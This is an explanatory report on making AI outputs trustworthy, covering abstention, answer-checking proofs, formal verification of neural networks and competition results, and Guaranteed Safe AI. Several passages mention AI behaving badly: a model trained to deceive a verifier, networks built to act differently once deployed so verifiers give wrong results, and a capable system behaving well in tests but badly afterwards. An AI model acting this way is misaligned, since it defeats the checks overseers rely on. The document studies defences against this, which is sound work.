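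Crook and colleagues do not intend these procedures for implementation and make no claims about running time. But their three-valued classifiers have a practical counterpart in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. A program can track its rounding errors and return $\bot$ when they are too large to determine the class.

### Trading answers for accuracy

Neural classifiers usually give each class a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. To let such a network abstain, Crook and colleagues choose a threshold of at least 0.5 and return a class only if its score exceeds the threshold. At most one class can exceed it. Machine learning researchers call the general approach *selective prediction*.

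The threshold helps only if wrong answers tend to have low scores. The two-neuron network from earlier in this report can give a wrong answer a high score. Its output is 1 for pressures at or above the limit and falls to 0 over the thousandth below it. At a pressure of −0.000001 it outputs 0.999, so even with a threshold of 0.99 the alarm sounds when it should be silent. A higher threshold shortens the range of such errors, but no threshold below 1 removes it. The abstaining alarm avoids this problem because it uses a known bound on the sensor's error, whereas a network's score comes with no such guarantee.

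The performance of a selective classifier therefore takes two numbers to describe. If it answers whenever its confidence $\kappa(x)$ is at least $t$, they are

$$\text{coverage} = \Pr[\kappa(x) \ge t], \qquad \text{selective error} = \Pr[\text{wrong answer} \mid \kappa(x) \ge t].$$

Raising $t$ reduces the coverage and, if the confidence score is good, the selective error. If the score is unrelated to whether the answer is right, a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time will still be wrong on 10% of the inputs it answers, however few it answers.

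The best threshold depends on the penalties for mistakes and abstentions. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and $c$ for an abstention. If an answer is right with probability $p$, giving it has an expected penalty of $1 - p$, so the system should abstain when $p$ is below $1 - c$.

For an alarm whose sensor noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, and whose readings are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the trade-off is as follows:

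| The program answers if the likelier signal has a probability of | Share of readings without an answer | Errors among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| at least 50% (always) | 0% | 1 in 250 |
| at least 95% | 1.6% | 1 in 4,700 |
| at least 99% | 2.3% | 1 in 29,000 |

Withholding about 2% of the answers makes errors more than a hundred times rarer. This is a very favourable case, because the engineer knows exactly how the noise behaves. For a trained network, the engineer has to estimate from data how confidence relates to error, for example with conformal prediction, which the section on statistical reliability explains.

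Language models present a further difficulty because the probability a model assigns to its answer is the probability of one particular wording, and a correct answer may have dozens of wordings that share the probability. A model can also write "I'm not sure", but this is also generated text, so its reliability needs testing like that of any other answer.

Comparisons of such models must count abstentions as well as errors. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, while another answers all 100 and gets 25 wrong. If the penalty is 1 for an error and $c$ for an abstention, the totals are $10 + 30c$ and 25, so the first model is better only if an abstention is penalized less than half as much as an error.

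### The consistent reasoning paradox

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) argue that any AI that reasons as people do must be able to say "I don't know". In their main example, a patient receives two treatments, with dosage rates $a_1$ and $a_2$ per second, and the problem is to choose how long each should last so that the total dose is 1 and the total time is as short as possible. The treatment with the higher rate should deliver the whole dose, so if $a_1 = 1/10$ and $a_2 = 1/2$, the answer is two seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. If the rates are equal, any division of the dose will do. Mathematically, this is almost the same problem as reconstructing the two-pixel image.

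A question can describe the same rate in many ways, such as "0.5", "1 divided by 2", or a program that computes approximations of it. An AI reasons consistently, in the paper's sense, if it answers correctly whichever description it gets.

Bastounis and colleagues consider a collection of such problems in which only one has several solutions. They prove that if each problem comes in one fixed wording, some program answers all of them correctly. Such a program can store an answer to the problem with equal rates and, for every other wording, compare the two rates until they differ. But any program that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often. They call this contrast the *consistent reasoning paradox*.

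One can make a given AI fail by putting its own code into the question. Let $a_2$ be 1/2, and let the question describe $a_1$ by a program that runs the AI on this same question. Until the AI answers, the program returns 1/2 as its approximation of $a_1$. If the AI answers after $q$ steps, the program settles on a value $2^{-q}$ above or below 1/2, whichever makes the answer wrong. The earlier approximations remain valid because they were off by only $2^{-q}$. Bastounis and colleagues calculate that one can write down a trillion questions on which any such AI fails, each at most about 3,300 characters longer than the AI's code if the programs are in MATLAB.

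They conclude that human-like intelligence in AI comes with human-like fallibility. The theorem supports this less than the wording suggests. One of their examples of consistent reasoning uses two phrasings of the question of whether Lisa, at 179 cm, is taller than John, at 178 cm. An AI can compare those numbers exactly, and the theorem doesn't imply that it will fail. The constructed failures involve numbers described by a program that contains the AI's own code. They affect any machine that must always answer such questions, but they don't explain why chatbots make mistakes on ordinary ones.

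Checking the answers is harder than finding them. Suppose the AI recommends the first treatment, and we learn from a reliable source that the second is a correct answer. The AI is then also right if the two rates are equal, and wrong if they are not. To check its answer, a program would have to determine whether two real numbers are equal, which no program can always do.

Random numbers don't help the checker either. Suppose a randomised checker gives the right verdict with a probability above 1/2 on every question in some collection. A deterministic program can then run the checker on the possible sequences of coin tosses until those that lead to one verdict make up more than half of the total probability. That verdict must be right. Bastounis and colleagues infer that an AI cannot be "almost sure" that it is correct, because either a program can determine this with certainty or no checker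 can do better than a coin toss. This applies only to guarantees that cover every question, so a checker could still give the right verdict on 99% of the questions people actually ask.

The paper's remedy is an AI that receives a question and a time limit of $M$ minutes. Within that limit, it outputs either "I know" with a correct answer and a proof, or "I don't know". For every problem with a single solution, the AI outputs "I know" if the time limit is long enough. For the problem with equal rates, it always outputs "I don't know", although any division of the dose would be right.

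Every program needs the time limit, because without it the program could determine which questions have only one solution, which no program can do. The questions that a trustworthy AI can answer must form a semi-decidable set. Bastounis and colleagues express this by placing the AI's "I don't know" function in a class called $\Sigma_1$. A program can approximate a function in this class by a sequence of outputs that starts at 0, may change to 1, and never changes back. The one-sided flag works in the same way.

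They also gave dosage problems to ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced, two chatbots from 2024. Both solved one example and failed on another. After solving a problem correctly, they could not judge whether a different proposed solution was also correct, even when given a correct solution to compare it with. These few examples don't measure a failure rate, and both chatbots are long out of date. The suggested improvement is less dated. A chatbot can pass recognised types of problem to a specialised program that gives up when it cannot solve a problem, which makes the chatbot trustworthy on those types even if it remains unreliable elsewhere.

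### Programs that check answers

If an answer comes with a proof, the user does not have to trust the system that produced it. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan formalised one version of this idea in the late 1980s as *program checking*. A checker for a function $f$ receives an input $x$ and a program $P$ that is supposed to compute $f$. It may run $P$ on $x$ and on other inputs.

- If $P$ is correct on every input, the checker accepts with high probability.
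- If $P(x)$ is wrong, the checker rejects with high probability.

If $P(x)$ is right but $P$ is wrong elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict. The checker must also be faster than any program that computes $f$, since otherwise it could compute $f(x)$ itself and compare the results.

In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds discovered a particularly simple check for matrix multiplication. Suppose a program outputs $C$ as the product of two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$. The checker chooses a list $r$ of $n$ random zeros and ones, computes $A(Br)$ and $Cr$, and accepts $C$ if they are equal. For $n = 1000$, this takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute the product the standard way.

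If $C$ is wrong, the matrix $D = C - AB$ has at least one nonzero entry, say in row $i$ and column $j$. Changing the $j$-th number in $r$ changes the $i$-th entry of $Dr$, so that entry can be 0 for at most one of the number's two possible values. The checker therefore detects the error with probability at least 1/2. After 20 independent rounds, the probability that it accepts a wrong product is below one in a million. The argument assumes exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, the two sides may differ slightly even when the program has made no mistake, so the checker needs a tolerance.

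*Certifying algorithms* make checking easier still by giving each answer along with a certificate, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to verify. Take the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, which is 18. A program can certify this by also returning the numbers 4 and −5, because

$$4 \cdot 252 - 5 \cdot 198 = 18.$$

The user checks this equation and confirms that 18 divides both 252 and 198. Any common divisor of the two numbers must also divide the left side, and hence 18, so none can be greater than 18. A wrong answer has no valid certificate. For example, 36 doesn't divide 198, and 9 can't be the right side of such an equation because every sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

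Requiring a certificate doesn't solve the alarm's problem, because no finite list of approximations can certify that the pressure is exactly 0. An alarm that had to supply a proof with each signal could not give any signal at that pressure, just as the classifier returns nothing at 0.

### Models that prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to learned models. In its motivating example, a student asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that score doesn't show whether 42 is right.

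In their set-up, the model gives an answer $y$ to an input $x$ and must then convince a *verifier*, a simple and efficient program that people have written for this particular task. The verifier asks the model a series of questions, each of which may depend on the earlier replies, and finally accepts or rejects the answer. Such an exchange is an *interactive proof*. If $F^*$ is the ground truth, the verifier must satisfy two conditions:

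- *Completeness:* some honest prover makes the verifier accept the correct answer $F^*(x)$ with certainty, for every $x$.
- *Soundness:* if $y$ is wrong, no prover can make the verifier accept it with a probability above $s$, for any $x$.

The number $s$ is the soundness error. The soundness condition covers provers that have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the verifier works, so it also covers a model trained badly or trained to deceive. Slides from an MIT course list efficiency as a third requirement, meaning a fast verifier, few rounds and short messages.

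These conditions concern the verifier. A model $P_\theta$ is *β-Self-Proving* if

$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts } P_\theta\text{'s answer to } x] \ge \beta$$

for inputs $x$ drawn from a stated source. The model's ability to prove its answers is thus an average over inputs, while the protection against wrong answers holds for each input separately. A model that often fails to prove its answers is inconvenient, but the user can see each failure.

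A β-Self-Proving model is also correct on at least a fraction $\beta - s$ of inputs, because the verifier accepts its answers with probability at least $\beta$ and accepts a wrong answer with probability at most $s$.

An accepted answer may be unlikely to be right even when $s$ is small. Suppose a model is wrong on all of a million questions and $s$ is 0.001. The verifier may accept about a thousand answers, all of them wrong. Retrying is risky for the same reason. Amit and colleagues advise a user whose answer fails the check to generate another one or find a better model. If the model keeps giving wrong answers, each with a 0.001 chance of acceptance, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one in a thousand attempts is 63%. The user can reduce this risk by running the verifier several times on each answer and requiring it to accept every time. With three independent runs, the soundness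 error falls to one in a billion.

Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such a model. In *Transcript Learning*, the model learns to imitate records of exchanges that the verifier accepted. In *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback*, the model generates its own exchanges, and training reinforces those the verifier accepts. They prove that Transcript Learning converges if the training problem is convex, among other assumptions. Training a deep network is generally not a convex problem, so the theorem is only a rough guide in practice.

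Amit and colleagues tested the approach by training a transformer to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers correct. According to a summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, the verifier accepted 96% of the answers after training with an annotated form of Transcript Learning. Euclid's algorithm already solves this task perfectly, so the experiment shows only that a network can learn to produce proofs.

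The second training method has had more influence. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of it. But training against a verifier doesn't make a model's later answers safe to believe, because the guarantee for each answer comes from running the verifier on it. During training, the verifier often compares the answer with a known solution, which a user with a new question doesn't have.

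The main limitation is that writing the verifier requires a precise definition of a correct answer. There is no such definition for recognising pedestrians. Some researchers instead use a trained model or a person as the judge, for instance in debates between two models, but nobody has proved that such a judge will reject a wrong answer. Another limitation is the time needed to produce a proof. In theory, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, but the honest prover may need an impractical amount of time.

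### Machine-checked mathematics

Proofs of single answers have gone furthest in mathematics, because a proof assistant such as Lean, Coq or Metamath can serve as the verifier for almost any theorem. A user writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Amit and colleagues count models that write proofs for these systems as self-proving models, along with AlphaGeometry, which proves geometry theorems at the level of the mathematical olympiads.

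The kernel checks a proof in the same way no matter who wrote it. If a language model writes a ten-thousand-line proof that nobody understands and the kernel accepts it, the formal statement follows from the axioms. This assumes that the kernel and the hardware work correctly, and that the proof contains no placeholders or additional axioms. The last condition is easy to check because Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses.

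Without formal proofs, people have to do the checking. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) discloses in detail how its authors used AI. They found and proved the results in the main text themselves, and used ChatGPT and Claude there only to look for mistakes. In the appendices, Claude Fable 5.1 helped substantially to extend one analysis and to prove some fairly standard lower bounds. The authors then verified and refined those proofs. A reader who doesn't want to recheck them has to trust that the authors were careful. If the proofs had been formalised, the reader could rely on a proof assistant's kernel instead, but would still have to read the statements.

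That reading is necessary because the kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Definitions in a proof assistant sometimes differ from the usual ones. Lean's mathematical library sets $1/0$ to 0, for example, so that division always has a result. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so $2 - 3$ is 0.

Suppose an engineer stores the pressure and its limit as natural numbers and writes the specification "the alarm sounds exactly when pressure − limit ≥ 0". This condition is right in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean the difference of two natural numbers is never negative, so the condition always holds and the specification requires the alarm to sound at every pressure. The kernel would therefore accept a proof that an alarm that never stops sounding meets the specification, which a correct alarm would violate.

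## Proving a stated property of a trained network

Formal verification proves, before anyone relies on a network, that the network has a stated property on a whole set of inputs, whereas a proof that comes with one answer covers only that answer. The property takes the place of the ground truth, so nobody needs to know the right answer for every input, only some feature that the right answers should have.

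In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang write a property of a trained network as a precondition on the input and a postcondition that the output must satisfy whenever the precondition holds. For local robustness, the precondition is that the input lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some labelled example, and the postcondition is that the network returns that example's label. Researchers became interested in this property because tiny changes to an input can make a network misclassify it. The paper shows a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a single pixel changes.

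Some properties relate more directly to a network's purpose. The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision by scoring each option and choosing the one with the lowest score. One of their ten standard properties requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed bound whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

The impossibility results for the alarm don't apply to a verifier. The alarm had to determine something about one real number from approximations of it. A verifier reads the network's weights, which are fractions it can store exactly, and reasons about all permitted inputs at once, so it never has to determine which one is the actual input.

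### A proof about the two-neuron alarm

The two-neuron network from earlier sounds the alarm when its output reaches 0.5. Let $p$ be the pressure and $x = 1000p + 1$, so that the limit is at $x = 1$. The activation function $\rho$ is usually known as ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". Subtracting the threshold from the network's output gives

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1) - 0.5,$$

and the alarm sounds whenever $y$ is positive. Suppose we want to prove that it sounds for every $x$ from 0.7 to 2.

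Interval arithmetic replaces each number by a range that must contain it. Here $\text{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 0.7 and 2. Since $x - 1$ lies between −0.3 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ lies between 0 and 1. Therefore

$$0.7 - 1 - 0.5 \le y \le 2 - 0 - 0.5,$$

so $y$ lies between −0.8 and 1.5. This is true, but it doesn't prove that $y$ is positive. The value −0.8 would need $x$ to be 0.7 in the first neuron and 2 in the second, and interval arithmetic has forgotten that it is the same $x$.

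Splitting the range at $x = 1$ and simplifying each case solves the problem:

- If $0.7 \le x \le 1$, the second neuron outputs 0, so $y = x - 0.5$, which is at least 0.2.
- If $1 \le x \le 2$, both neurons pass on their input, so $y = x - (x-1) - 0.5 = 0.5$.

Without the simplification, interval arithmetic on the second case still gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5. Cutting that case into shorter pieces would also work. The lower bound on a piece of length $d$ is $0.5 - d$, so three pieces are enough. But for an image with 784 pixels, cutting the range of each pixel into three would produce about $10^{374}$ pieces.

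Bound propagation, the method behind most current tools, keeps track of $x$ without splitting. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input $h$ of a neuron lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

$$\alpha h \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(h) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(h-l)}{u-l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $h = x - 1$, $l = -0.3$ and $u = 1$, the upper line gives

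$$y \ge x - \frac{x - 0.7}{1.3} - 0.5.$$

The right side grows with $x$ and equals 0.2 at $x = 0.7$, so $y$ is positive on the whole range. The lower line gives an upper bound on $y$ that depends on the slope $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$ the bound is 1.5, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is 0.5, which is exact. A good tool searches for slopes that give tight bounds.

In a network with many layers, the gaps between the lines and the true function add up, and the final bound is often too loose to prove the property. *Branch and bound* combines such bounds with case splitting. The tool first computes bounds for the whole set of inputs. If they prove the property, it stops. If it finds an input that violates the property, it reports this counterexample. Otherwise, it picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into one case for each sign, and repeats the process on both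 cases.

A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it can also settle every property, given enough time. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, as the failed attempt shows. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks with linear conditions, because once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed, the network is a linear function and linear programming can settle the question exactly. Each neuron whose input sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network, with 300 neurons, has up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. A tool is useful only if its bounds settle nearly all of these cases in large groups.

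### How hard verification is

Verifying a ReLU network means deciding whether some input satisfies given linear conditions and leads to an output that satisfies others. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that this problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange later repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer.

The problem is in NP because a positive answer is easy to check. Someone who knows the sign of every neuron's input can hand over this list, and a linear program does the rest. It is NP-hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron

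$$\text{ReLU}\big((1-a) + (1-b) + c - 2\big)$$

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. Let the first output of the network be 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so that it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The variables must not take values such as 0.5, so two more neurons per variable compute

$$\text{ReLU}(a) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a - 0.5),$$

which is 0 at $a = 0$ and $a = 1$ and positive in between. The second output adds these up and must not exceed 0. A verifier that can say whether any input meets both conditions has solved the puzzle.

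*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set of such puzzles, used in the field's annual competition. The puzzles have up to 100 variables, and three of the seven tools solved all 100 puzzles. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a particular network may be easy to verify even though no known method handles every network of moderate size in reasonable time.

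Properties of transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to prove. A transformer encoder, for example, reads a whole text and either accepts or rejects it. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2025) proves that no program can decide whether any input makes an encoder accept, if the program must work for every encoder of the idealised kind that theorists usually study. The rough reason is that the input may have any length, so it can spell out an entire computation, and an encoder with unlimited precision can check whether each step follows from the last.

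Fixed-width arithmetic makes the question decidable, another case in which a finite grid removes an impossibility. The question can still be NEXPTIME-hard, which provably rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. Limiting the length of the text also makes the question decidable, since a program can try every text. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens, too many to try.

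### What the tools manage

The VNN-COMP competition has run every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample.

The 2026 competition had 3,618 instances on 553 networks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Eleven teams entered thirteen tools. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. First place went to α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound and had also won in 2025. Its results from 2025 show how much depends on the task:

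| Task | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 100% |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 22 | 131 | 85% |
| Images in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| Images in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
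| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 100% |

When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu properties, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

The number of parameters poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify. All instances for the largest network were solved, but there were only 18, and some allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, yet more than a third of their instances remained unsolved, because attention involves products and exponentials that linear functions approximate badly.

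These shares also don't estimate how often verification would succeed on ordinary images. For the two larger image tasks and the transformers, the proposers left out images that a basic method could verify at once. For the transformers, they also left out images for which a standard attack found a counterexample. These exclusions make the results more informative about the tools but less so about the networks. The winning team, α,β-CROWN, proposed these three tasks and several others, so it had some influence on what was tested.

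α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95%, across the sixteen regular tasks of 2025. But 1,080 of those instances concern sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and all of the networks are far smaller than current language models.

### Who verifies the verifier?

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. But a claim that no counterexample exists usually comes with nothing to check, so relying on it means trusting that the verifier has no bugs.

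Some verification tools report false properties as proved. SoundnessBench, a task in a 2025 competition, consisted of 50 false properties whose counterexamples the proposers had hidden from standard searches. NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as proved, and CORA reported 18. One of the competition's two scoring schemes gave the tools points for these incorrect results. Another tool, SobolBox, looks for violations at carefully chosen points and reports a property as true if it finds none. It reported 795 of the sentence properties as proved, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all but 433. SobolBox's developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

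The scoring rules only partly discourage this kind of guessing. A correct result earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. A tool also avoids the penalty for a false claim of proof if no other tool finds a counterexample.

The same question arises for vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, which its developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. A good competition result is evidence that the tool works, but of the same sort as a low error rate on a test set. The better remedy is to require a checkable proof with each claim, as in the previous section, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition.

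### Certificates from random sampling

Exact methods are hard to apply when every pixel of a large image may change. *Randomized smoothing* avoids this difficulty by changing the classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) constructs a smoothed classifier $g$ from any network $f$. For each input, $g$ returns the class that $f$ would choose most often when random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every pixel.

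Suppose $f$ chooses class $A$ with probability at least $p_A$ under this noise, and every other class with probability at most $p_B$, which is smaller. Then $g$ returns $A$ for every input within the distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(z(p_A) - z(p_B)\big),$$

where $z(p)$ is the number below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$, and distance means ordinary Euclidean length. If all we know about the other classes is that $p_B \le 1 - p_A$, the radius is $\sigma z(p_A)$.

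The simpler formula has a geometric explanation. Among all networks with the same $p_A$, the easiest to fool returns $A$ on one side of a flat boundary and something else on the other. For that network, the distance from the input to the boundary is $\sigma z(p_A)$. For any network with the same $p_A$, an attacker therefore has to move the input at least that far before $A$ loses its majority.

The alarm is such a network. If the alarm is exact, the pressure is 0.02 and the noise has $\sigma = 0.01$, the alarm sounds for 97.7% of the noisy pressures. Since $z(0.977)$ is 2, the radius is 0.02, which is exactly the distance to the limit.

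Nobody can calculate $p_A$ for a real network, so the method estimates it. A typical run classifies 100,000 noisy copies of the image and derives a lower bound for $p_A$ that is valid with 99.9% confidence. If this bound isn't above 1/2, the method abstains. The certificate is not quite a proof, because with probability up to one in a thousand the random copies are unrepresentative and the stated radius is too large. This probability comes only from the method's own random draws and doesn't depend on where the images come from, so the guarantee also holds for images that an attacker has chosen without knowing the draws.

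The sample size also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound for $p_A$ is 0.99993 and the radius is about $3.8\sigma$, however robust the classifier is. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise.

Cohen and colleagues reported a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, that was both correct and certified within a distance of 0.5 on 49% of the test images. Each image has 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.5 could move a single value by half its range or, if spread evenly, move every value by only 0.0013, about a third of the step between adjacent levels on a 256-level brightness scale.

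### A robust answer can be wrong

The proof that $y$ is positive for $x$ between 0.7 and 2 shows that the two-neuron alarm sounds at every pressure from −0.0003 to 0.001. The alarm should stay silent below 0, so this valid proof shows that the alarm is wrong on the negative part of this range.

Some measures of robustness are designed not to count this kind of error. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define an input's *maximal safe radius* as the distance from it within which the network gives the same answer, right or wrong. The alarm wrongly sounds at a pressure of −0.0001 and keeps sounding down to −0.0005, so its safe radius at −0.0001 is 0.0004.

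Their definition of local robustness uses the true label instead. This is better, but it assumes that the true label doesn't change within the chosen distance, which is false near the boundary between two classes. For example, the pressure 0.0001 has the label "sound". If the chosen distance is 0.0003, the two-neuron alarm passes the test because it sounds throughout that range, but a perfect alarm would fail because it falls silent just below 0.

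Where the assumption holds, local robustness guarantees that the network labels every input in the region correctly. But the regions are small. For the vision transformers in the competition, each pixel value could change by at most one brightness level out of 255. A new photograph of the same street taken a second later would probably differ by more than that in thousands of pixels. The proofs cover only the test images and near-copies of them, while a network in use mostly receives other images. One can also run the verifier on each new image, but without the true label it can prove only the weaker kind of robustness.

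### Properties that nobody can write down

A network that recognises pedestrians has no formal specification, and neither does the cat detector that Crook and colleagues use as an example. In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2022) regard this as typical of perception tasks and as one of the main obstacles to verifying AI.

When verification researchers can't write the property they want formally, they usually substitute one they can. In the competition's sentence task, for example, an embedding turns each sentence into a point with 30 coordinates. The proposers generated paraphrases of a sentence, took the smallest box containing their points, and required the classifier, a chatbot filter, to give every point in the box the same class. α,β-CROWN refuted 647 of these 1,080 properties, but most points in a box correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample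 may be something nobody could type. A proof may not cover every paraphrase, because one the proposers didn't generate may lie outside the box.

In another task, a network generates pictures of a car at a requested distance, and the property to prove is that the car appears at about that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. A successful proof therefore shows that the two networks agree, which can happen even if they share a mistake.

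Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead of the network. An engineer can require, for example, that a car never come within two metres of any object in front of it while moving. This specification is precise and concerns what people care about, but proving it requires a mathematical description of everything between the camera and the brakes, as well as the street.

### The network that actually runs

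Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the network in use rounds them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that these are different mathematical objects and that a proof about one need not hold for the other.

They distinguish *theoretical soundness*, where the verifier's bounds contain the real-number output, from *practical soundness*, where the bounds contain every output the deployed network might produce. They prove that even for a simple sum, interval arithmetic with careful rounding is theoretically sound but not, in general, practically sound. Its bounds do contain the rounded sum if the verifier is given an order of addition that produces the most extreme result. Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the deployed network would still round.

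Researchers tested well-known verifiers on networks built to behave differently once deployed, and all of the verifiers gave wrong results. They conclude that a verifier must account for the deployment environment and argue that this makes verification considerably harder computationally.

The finding matters most when the supplier of a network is not trusted. It doesn't show that networks trained in the ordinary way often violate the properties proved about them. For those networks, a margin can help. If a proof shows that the winning score leads by at least $m$, and each deployed score is within $e$ of its real-number value, then the deployed network gives the same answer when $m > 2e$. In the alarm example the margin is 0.2, while a single rounding in the coarse BF16 format changes a number of this size by less than 0.01. For a deep network, however, the guaranteed value of $e$ may be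 far larger than the errors that usually occur, and the margin can be too small to meet this condition.

Another option is to control the environment. The deterministic software described earlier removes one source of variation by fixing the order of addition. Szász and colleagues also consider fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have known limits, promising for practically sound verification. Some toolmakers already claim more than theoretical soundness. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say it is sound for floating-point numbers on ordinary processors. Despite "explicit claims", Szász and colleagues know of no method that is sound when the order of operations can vary unpredictably.

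Randomized smoothing has the same weakness. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) gives an example where the certified radius is 1.26 but there is a counterexample at a distance of 0.8. It also gives a fix for images with whole-number pixel values that requires almost no extra computation.

Rounding has also caused problems in the competition. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Allowing a small tolerance for rounding changes the property being checked. On the range from $x = 0.5$ to $x = 2$, the alarm's $y$ is never negative, and it is exactly 0 at the lower end. If the rules tolerate an input of 0.499999, where $y$ is −0.000001, one tool can give a valid proof that $y$ is never negative on the range while another gives a counterexample that the rules accept.

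Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the original conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed versions of the software. If the output misses the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The organisers' computation is also rounded, so a borderline case may give a different result in another computing environment.

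### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal in this tradition would apply proofs to the effects of AI systems on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with Seshia and Barrett among them, propose an approach with three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
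- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that the chance of an unacceptable effect stays below some bound. For the alarm, the world model might include how fast the pressure can rise and a maximum sensor error of 0.01. The specification might require a signal at least ten seconds before the tank reaches a dangerous pressure. The verifier would then prove that the alarm's program meets this requirement.

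Supporters of the approach argue that testing can't cover situations nobody has thought of, and that a capable system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. A proof covers every situation the world model allows. It also makes the assumptions explicit, so people can argue about them.

One task in the competition concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. To describe the possible images, the proposers put a second network in front of it that generates each image from the aircraft's position, its angle and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. In 2025, six of the seven tools solved all 60 instances. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce but no others, so they cover a snowy runway only if the generator can produce an image of one.

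Critics doubt that formal verification can scale as far as its proponents hope. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs concern symbols, not physical things, so a proof about the world is only as good as the model of the world it relies on. He considers the most worrying threats, such as engineered diseases, far too complex to model precisely enough. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the present state of the world, which nobody has. Some properties are also hard to specify. "The tank doesn't burst" is easy to formalise, but "this text doesn't help anyone to do harm" would require a theory of what readers might do with it.

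Ammann (2025), who co-authored the proposal, replied in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the aim was always a guarantee relative to a model, and that a model need not describe everything. It can be deliberately pessimistic, for instance by allowing the pressure to rise faster than it ever does. Engineers already rely on such models for bridges and aircraft.

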